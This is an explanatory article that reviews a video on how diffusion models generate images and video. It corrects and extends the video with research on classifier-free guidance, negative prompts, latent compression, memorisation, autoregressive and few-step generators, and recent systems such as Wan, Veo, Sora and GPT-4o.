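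Ramesh and colleagues used small versions of the system to measure how much the prior helps. When they skipped it and gave text vectors to a decoder trained on image vectors, the FID was 16.55 (lower is better), probably partly because text vectors lie in a separate cone that the decoder had not been trained on. A decoder trained on text vectors from the start scored 9.16, and the full system scored 7.99. Human judges preferred the full system's pictures to those of the text-vector decoder 57 per cent of the time for realism and 53 per cent for fit to the caption, each with a margin of about 3 points. So the direct route in the video can work nearly as well if the decoder is trained on text vectors.

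Welch also credits the approach with an "incredible level of prompt adherence". Its designers instead claimed more variety than other systems, with "minimal loss in photorealism and caption similarity".

DALL-E 2 provides better evidence for the hat arithmetic than the hat example. Ramesh and colleagues subtracted one caption's text vector from another's, rotated a photo's image vector part of the way towards the difference, and decoded the result. In their examples, an adult lion became a cub, and a winter landscape became an autumn one. They also showed that the words nearest to a vector can be a poor guide to what it contains. CLIP labelled a photo of an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod with 99.98 per cent confidence, but the decoder produced apples from the same vector and never produced an iPod.

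### Getting the text into the network

In all these systems, the diffusion network receives the text as an extra input $c$, along with the noisy picture and the noise level. This is called conditioning, and the training loss otherwise stays the same. Knowing that the picture shows a tree makes it easier to separate the picture from the noise, so training on captioned pictures teaches the network to use the caption.

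The simplest method is to add the text vector to numbers the network already uses. DALL-E 2's decoder adds the CLIP vector to the one that encodes the noise level. Transformers process text as separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The decoder also converts the CLIP vector into four extra tokens and appends them to the output of a separate text encoder.

Cross-attention keeps the words of the prompt separate. It works like attention in a language model, except that the queries come from regions of the picture and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. A region where a trunk is emerging can draw mostly on "tree", while one near the bottom edge can draw mostly on "desert".

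Stable Diffusion uses cross-attention, so it needs more than one vector per prompt. The narration doesn't make this clear, but Welch adds in his notes that the model receives a 77 × 512 array, taken from the text encoder before it condenses the prompt into one vector. He is right that the model receives an array, but in Stable Diffusion 2, the version he used, its size is 77 × 1024. The model card on Hugging Face lists a larger text encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-H, whose vectors have 1,024 entries. The figure of 512 is the width of the base text encoder in the original CLIP paper.

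### Amplifying the prompt

Conditioning alone steers the picture too weakly. When Welch asks Stable Diffusion 2 for a tree in a desert using only conditioning, he gets a desert and a shadow but no tree. He reproduces the problem on the toy spiral by labelling its inner part as people, the middle as dogs and the outer part as cats. A network given the labels recovers the overall shape but mixes up some people and dogs, and a cat point he follows stops short of the curve.

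A network that followed its conditioning perfectly would need no guidance. He explains that a real network falls short because it has to learn the whole spiral and its parts at once, and learning the whole overpowers learning the parts. This is plausible but not established. Bradley and Nakkiran write in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) that conditioning performs poorly "for reasons that are unclear".

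The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the computer blanks out the label or caption in a random share of the examples, so that the same network also learns to work without one. A share of 10 or 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse. During generation, the computer runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and combines the outputs. In the video's notation,

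$$f_{\text{guided}} = f(x,t) + \alpha\,\big[f(x,t,c) - f(x,t)\big].$$

Suppose the output is (1, 0) without the prompt and (1, 0.5) with it. The difference, (0, 0.5), is what the prompt contributes. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is (1, 0.5), the same as the output of ordinary conditioning. With $\alpha = 3$, it is (1, 0) + 3 · (0, 0.5) = (1, 1.5). The first coordinate, which is the same in both outputs, doesn't change, and the prompt's contribution triples.

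Ho and Salimans start from the conditioned output instead and write $f(x,t,c) + w\,[f(x,t,c) - f(x,t)]$. The two formulas agree if $w = \alpha - 1$. For $w = 2$, the example gives (1, 0.5) + 2 · (0, 0.5), again (1, 1.5). Setting the weight to 0 therefore gives ordinary conditioning in their paper but removes the prompt's effect in the video's formula. Welch mentions both conventions in his notes and says he chose the simpler one.

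The method's name refers to an older technique, which trained a separate classifier on noisy pictures and used its slope to push the picture towards the desired class. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c) - \nabla\log p(x) = \nabla\log p(c\mid x),$$

so the difference between the two outputs already points towards pictures that a classifier would match to the prompt with more confidence. It also tends to give better pictures. *Generative Models* (2026) explains this by the fact that a classifier can ignore most of a picture and still get the label right.

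With guidance, Welch's cat point reaches its part of the spiral, and the points of all three classes fit their sections closely. In the desert, a tiny tree appears once $\alpha$ is around 2, and it grows larger and more detailed as he raises $\alpha$ further.

### Variety for fidelity

The video doesn't mention what guidance costs. Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. Besides FID, they used the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognizes the pictures with confidence and the set covers many classes. These are their results for 256 steps, with the guidance scale converted to the video's convention:

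| $\alpha$ | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both numbers. Strong guidance makes the pictures easier to recognize, but they also look more alike and have oversaturated colours. FID gets worse because the pictures no longer vary as much as real photos. A little guidance also helps later models. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a scale of 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based image generator, from 9.62 to 2.27.

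### What does guided generation sample from?

At each noise level, the guided score is the slope of $\log\big[p_t(x\mid c)^{\alpha}\,p_t(x)^{1-\alpha}\big]$, but the finished pictures don't necessarily follow the distribution $p(x\mid c)^{\alpha}\,p(x)^{1-\alpha}$, which gives extra weight to pictures that fit the prompt especially well. Bradley and Nakkiran showed this with a "picture" made of a single number. With the prompt, the number follows a bell curve of variance 1, and without it, one of variance 2, both centred on zero. For $\alpha = 3$, the distribution $p(x\mid c)^{3}\,p(x)^{-2}$ has variance 0.5, but their exact formulas give about 0.39 for guided DDPM and 0.25 for guided DDIM.

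Both methods overshoot, but by different amounts, so the video's statement that DDPM and DDIM lead to the same distribution is true in theory only without guidance. Users of image generators rarely switch guidance off. The guided scores at different noise levels don't belong to any single noising process, because raising densities to a power and then adding noise gives a different result from adding the noise first.

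Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived what deterministic guidance does sample from. It is the expected distribution multiplied by a correction,

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\alpha(\alpha-1)\int g^2\,\big\|\nabla\log p_s(x_s\mid c)-\nabla\log p_s(x_s)\big\|^2\,ds\Big),$$

where the integral follows the path $x_s$ that leads to the finished picture. Pictures become rarer if the scores with and without the prompt disagreed strongly along the way. In the bell-curve example, they disagree more the further a point is from the centre, so the correction thins out the edges, and DDIM's result is narrower than expected. The formula also suggests that constant guidance puts too much weight on the noisiest steps. Jiang and Ma tried a schedule that concentrates guidance on intermediate noise levels, and at high guidance strengths it reduced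 oversaturation in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

These distortions may depend on the number of dimensions. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, simulated guidance towards one of two clusters. Strong guidance pushed the points past their target and bunched them together in two dimensions, but hardly did so in 200. This is because high-dimensional pictures go through a sharp transition that settles their class while they are still half-finished. After that, the scores with and without the prompt are the same, so the bracket in the guidance formula is zero and guidance has no further effect. If this explanation is right, the close fit on the video's spiral may partly be a distortion peculiar to two dimensions.

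Real image generators work in thousands of dimensions, though, and still lose variety. Pavasovic and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions still being finite. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, point to the network instead. (This is the Yuan who explained the blurry tree.) Without a prompt, networks produce much worse pictures than with one, so this team models unprompted pictures as one broad bell curve and prompted ones as several clusters around the same average $\bar\mu$. Guidance then moves the centre $\mu_k$ of each cluster to

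$$\bar\mu + \alpha\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu),$$

which exaggerates whatever sets it apart from the average. It also draws the results towards the one picture that generation would reach from a start of all zeros instead of random noise. The team found both effects in large image models and proved, within their model, that the crowding has a limit. Their starting point seems closer to practice than the exact scores Pavasovic and colleagues assume, and exaggeration of this kind would fit the garish colours, and perhaps the growing tree.

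### Negative prompts and Wan's text encoder

Wan 2.1, the video generator from the opening, replaces the empty prompt with a text $n$ that lists unwanted features:

$$f_{\text{guided}} = f(x,t,n) + \alpha\,\big[f(x,t,c) - f(x,t,n)\big].$$

If the network outputs (1, −0.5) for the negative prompt and again (1, 0.5) for the actual prompt, $\alpha = 3$ gives (1, 2.5) instead of (1, 1.5). The push is stronger because it also moves away from the unwanted features. This needs no extra training, since the network handles the list like any other prompt. The method does need guidance, because at $\alpha = 1$ the negative prompt cancels out. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the same rule in the other convention.

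Wan's standard list is in Chinese and includes extra fingers and walking backwards. When Welch generates an astronaut on a horse without the list, parts of the scene look cartoonish and no longer fit together.

A Chinese list works because Wan encodes prompts with umT5, a multilingual language model, rather than CLIP. According to *Wan* (2025), the model's technical report, the developers chose umT5 because it handles both Chinese and English, did better at composition than the other language models they tried, and made training converge faster. It outputs a sequence of 512 token vectors, which enter the network through cross-attention.

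Welch introduces text control through CLIP's shared space of pictures and words, and says only near the end that the encoder may come from CLIP "or elsewhere". A text encoder doesn't need such a space. Wan's text encoder, umT5, learned from text alone, and the diffusion network learns from captioned images and videos which token vectors go with which visual content. Wan's developers trained a separate model to write captions that were detailed enough for this. They also used a CLIP-style model to find pictures of celebrities, landmarks and film characters while preparing the training data.

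## How was the video received, and does it describe today's generators?

The written responses to the video are favourable but few, and dated audience figures are scarce. The best comparison comes from the mailing list where Sanderson announced all five guest videos. By December 2025, the announcement of Welch's video had 186 likes, 7 comments and 9 reshares, if the three unlabelled numbers follow the usual order of the newsletter service Substack. The other guest announcements had between 49 and 132 likes. These figures reflect the response of newsletter readers, not of viewers in general. The second most-liked announcement was also for a video about AI, so the subject may explain much of the lead.

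On 21 August 2025, 3Blue1Brown published *How AI connects text and images*, a two-minute clip on CLIP. A summary site later recorded 120,793 views and probably 3,759 likes. Short clips reach a different audience, so the clip's view count can't substitute for the full video's.

The blogger Sharda had followed an MIT lecture on diffusion in 2023, but learned from the video that the computer adds fresh noise during generation and that the network predicts all the noise at once. Both points had also surprised Welch. The hat arithmetic impressed Sharda most. On the fast.ai forum, a user named Gagan recommended the video in a one-line post that got one like, which isn't an endorsement by the course.

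Ray Data Co's notes from April 2026, probably written by an AI agent, contain the longest recommendation. They rank the video above the original DDPM paper for non-specialists and praise Welch for pointing out where the two-dimensional illustration stops being accurate.

Detailed criticism of the video is hard to find. The most substantive is a correction to its explanation of the blurry tree by Chenyang Yuan, who helped with the video. The correction doesn't seem to have spread widely. Sharda, Wang and Ray Data Co all repeat the narration's explanation without mentioning Yuan's.

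Ray Data Co also concludes that all modern image and video generators use diffusion. Welch invites this reading by saying at the start that the current generation of models "works using a process known as diffusion". That was a fair summary of video generators, but it was already too broad for image generators in July 2025.

### The compressed space where diffusion happens

Welch speaks only of pixels in the narration, but Stable Diffusion and Wan 2.1 work in latent space, which means they add and remove noise in a compressed version of the picture. Welch mentions this only in his written notes, where he explains that the noise in his opening shots doesn't look like plain black-and-white speckle because a decoder has turned random latent values into frames.

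The compressor is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder $E$ turns a picture $x$ into a smaller array $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ produces an approximation of the picture from $z$. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $D(E(x))$. According to Wang, the first version of Stable Diffusion turns a 512 × 512 picture with three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers, into a 64 × 64 × 4 latent array of 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

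Once the autoencoder works, the developers train the diffusion network on latent arrays. To generate a picture, the computer starts from random latents, removes the noise step by step and runs the decoder once at the end. The formulas for DDPM, DDIM and guidance stay the same, with $z$ in place of $x$, because they don't require the coordinates to be pixels. The axes of Welch's scatter plot would stand for latent values.

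Wang says each step takes roughly 48 times fewer operations, but the actual reduction depends on the network. The number of grid positions falls by a factor of 64, and a full attention layer compares every position with every other, so it makes 64² = 4,096 times fewer comparisons.

Dieleman (2026) explains in *Building Generative Image & Video Models at Scale* that JPEG and video codecs are unsuitable because they are designed to make files small and obscure the structure that a generator has to learn. A learned encoder keeps the image's grid structure at a coarser resolution. It mostly compresses local texture, and the animals in his example pictures remain recognizable in the latents. The compression permanently loses some detail, so even a perfect diffusion network could produce only pictures that the decoder can generate.

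### What video needs beyond still images

Dieleman illustrates the problem with a 30-second full HD clip at 30 frames per second, which contains 900 frames of 1920 × 1080 pixels, or 5.6 billion numbers for a single training example. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an encoder can also compress across time.

According to its developers' technical report, Wan 2.1 shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 832 × 480 pixels becomes 21 latent frames of 104 × 60 positions, with 16 numbers at each position. The encoder keeps the first frame separate, so that it can also handle still images, and merges the other 80 in groups of four. In total, the clip goes from 97 million numbers to 2.1 million, a 46-fold reduction. Dieleman says learned compression often makes video about a hundred times smaller. Wan reduces the number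 of positions almost 250-fold, but it stores 16 values at each position instead of three.

The transformer then cuts every latent frame into patches of 2 × 2 positions, which gives 52 × 30 × 21 = 32,760 patches for this clip. Each patch is a vector in the sequence, like a word in a language model. In every attention layer, each patch can draw on every other patch across all frames (over a billion pairs), which is how the astronaut's suit can stay the same throughout the clip.

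Wang describes a design that needs less compute because it splits attention into two steps. Each patch first attends to the others in its own frame and then to the same position in other frames. If the astronaut walks across the picture, the same position a second later shows only background, so information about the suit has to travel indirectly through several layers.

A language model may use only earlier words, but a video transformer of this kind removes noise from the whole clip at once, so early frames can adapt to later ones. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a summary of an interview with the developers of OpenAI's video generator, gives this as the reason they chose diffusion. Models that generate frame by frame tend to lose quality as the clip goes on. Welch shows Wan's output but doesn't explain the compression or the patches.

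### Why the output isn't a copy of the training data

The video's argument also has a gap. Welch says that the network learns to point back towards the original data distribution, but it only ever sees a finite number of pictures from that distribution. If the training set consists of the pictures $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, the best possible guess of the clean picture is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x] = \sum_i w_i\, x^{(i)}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big\|x - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}\big\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right),$$

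with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. It is a weighted average of the training pictures, and those closest to the noisy one count most. Suppose there are two, at squared distances of 1 and 2. When the noise has variance 1, the closer picture counts 1.65 times as much as the other. At variance 0.01 it counts about 5 × 10²¹ times as much. By the end of generation, one training picture has all the weight, and the network returns a copy of it. A perfect network trained on a fixed set of dots along the spiral would send every point to one of those dots and leave the gaps between them empty.

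So diffusion models make new pictures only because their networks do not reach the training optimum. In *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2025), Kamb and Ganguli traced this to two limits of convolutional networks, which process a picture through small windows. Each part of the output depends only on its neighbourhood, and the network treats all positions alike. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best guess under these limits. A model that makes this guess assembles a picture from small patches of many different training pictures, chosen to fit their surroundings.

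Their formula involves no training, yet it predicted the individual outputs of trained networks. Given the same starting noise as the networks, it explained a median of 94 to 96 per cent of the variation between pixels on four standard collections of small images. The figure fell to about 77 per cent for a network that also used attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. The theory also accounts for the extra fingers often seen in generated images. If each patch depends only on its neighbours late in the process, a hand can end up with six fingers.

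The cause of this locality is in dispute. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues found in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that the best linear denoiser behaves just as locally, although nothing in its design forces it to. They conclude that the locality comes from the data, since nearby pixels in photographs resemble each other much more than distant ones. This would help explain why transformers, which have no small windows, also produce new pictures.

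Training time also affects copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when a network begins to produce good pictures and when it later begins to copy its training pictures. Good pictures appeared equally early whatever the size of the training set, but copying began later in proportion to the number of pictures. With ten times as many pictures, developers can train about ten times longer before copying starts. If the training set is larger than a certain size, which depends on the network, copying never starts.

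Image generators can copy pictures that occur many times in their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. An automatic comparison found near-copies of 94 training pictures, a tiny share even though these were the pictures most likely to be copied.

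### Pictures made token by token

Four months before Welch's video came out, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that works differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, dated 25 March 2025, describes it as significantly more capable than the company's DALL-E 3 models and able to put text into pictures reliably. According to the addendum, DALL-E "operates as a diffusion model", while the new generator is autoregressive and part of the language model itself.

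An autoregressive generator produces a picture $x$ as a sequence of pieces, each of which depends on the prompt $c$ and on the pieces before it:

$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c).$$

In the usual design, an encoder turns pictures into grids of tokens from a fixed list, much like the word pieces of a text. The transformer learns to predict the next token, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. A grid of 32 × 32 tokens takes 1,024 predictions in a row. This process involves no noise to remove and no field of arrows, so Sanderson's 2024 chapters on language models describe it much better than Welch's video does. Dieleman says guidance also works for autoregressive models, although he finds it especially effective for diffusion.

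One benefit is that the same model reads the request and draws the picture. According to the newsletter Interconnects, when a language model rewrote the user's prompt for a separate image generator, asking for no elephant could cause one to appear in the picture.

However, OpenAI's word "autoregressive" may not describe the whole system. Interconnects reported in 2025 that the best outside guess was that GPT-4o first lays out the image in tiles from top left to bottom right, then passes this rough version to a diffusion model, which starts from it instead of from random noise. OpenAI also hinted at this design in its launch post, where one sample picture shows a whiteboard sketch of tokens passing through a transformer and then a diffusion model to become pixels. If GPT-4o does work like this, the video's account applies to its last stage.

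Some video generators combine the methods in another way. They produce frames in order, as a language model produces words, and use diffusion within each frame. Dieleman names Genie, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive worlds, as an example. An interactive system can't denoise the whole clip at once, because later frames depend on what the user does.

### From fifty steps to three

Developers have also reduced the number of steps. Guidance normally requires two runs of the network per step, so the 50 steps in Welch's demonstration take 100 runs. In Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2026), the researcher Chieh-Hsin Lai distinguishes two ways to speed this up. One is to follow the same path with better numerical methods, as DDIM does. The other is to train a network to jump along the path.

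The second approach relies on generation without fresh noise, where each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. In progressive distillation, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, a student network learns to cover two of its teacher's steps in one. Then it becomes the teacher of the next student, so five rounds reduce 64 steps to 2. Consistency models, introduced in 2023, learn a function $F$ that goes straight to the end of the path. For any two points $x_t$ and $x_s$ on the same path, training enforces

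$$F(x_t, t) = F(x_s, s), \qquad F(x, 0) = x.$$

Such a jump doesn't produce a blurry average, because $F$ predicts the one sharp picture that this particular noise leads to. The jump is much harder to learn, since one run has to replace about fifty. Dieleman therefore describes a compromise with a few shorter jumps, three in his example.

The video's field of arrows is still the basis of these methods, because it defines the paths. However, the video's description of a point moving from noise to an image in dozens of small steps no longer fits a generator that takes only three steps.

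### The generators of late 2026

Developers' accounts of video generation still agree with Welch on the main point. Dieleman, who works on Google DeepMind's generative media team, says that most modern video generators denoise the whole clip together. Namjoshi's post for Google AI, *How do AI video generation models work?*, lists diffusion, consistency over time and autoencoders as the topics one has to understand. Welch explains diffusion thoroughly but covers autoencoders only in his notes.

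Documents on particular systems allow a closer comparison:

| System | Method | What applies from the video |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Diffusion on latents | Nearly everything, including both ways of generating |
| Wan 2.1 | Flow matching on latents | Field of arrows, guidance and negative prompts, but no fresh noise |
| Veo 3 | Diffusion on latents of picture and sound together | The general account of noise removal; sound is missing |
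| Sora 2 | Diffusion transformer on patches of space and time | The general account of noise removal |
| GPT-4o images | Token by token | The transformer; noise removal only if a diffusion stage follows |

The entry for Veo 3 is based on Google's 2025 technical report. All five systems date from 2025 or earlier. Three days after Welch's video, Wan's developers released Wan 2.2, whose larger models use two networks, one for the noisy early steps and one for the later steps. This fits Welch's point that the arrows are coarse when noise is heavy and fine when it is light.

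Image generators are harder to classify. OpenAI's statement of March 2025 about its method concerned GPT-4o, whose image generator the company has since replaced several times, so it doesn't settle how the later models work. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, reports more consistent edits and more accurate infographics. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, says that people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products and that the new version is 50 per cent faster. The increase in speed could come from fewer steps, a smaller network or better hardware.

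Google's image generator Nano Banana is a similar case. Dieleman's team works on it, but in his talk he doesn't say whether it uses diffusion. When asked about its recognizable style, he attributes part of it to guidance and probably more to later training on human preferences, in which developers choose the kind of picture the model should tend to produce. Welch's video doesn't cover this later training, and the model it describes learns only from its dataset. Dieleman also considers the choice of training data underrated, and he doesn't disclose his team's practices because they are part of what sets its models apart.

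Welch ends by saying that to make lifelike pictures and video, "All you need is language." Current systems accept much more than language. Developers add controls for camera movement and for the speed and timing of events, often after the main training, because few training clips come with such labels. Dieleman points out that someone who wants to appear in a generated video will manage it faster with a photo than with a description.
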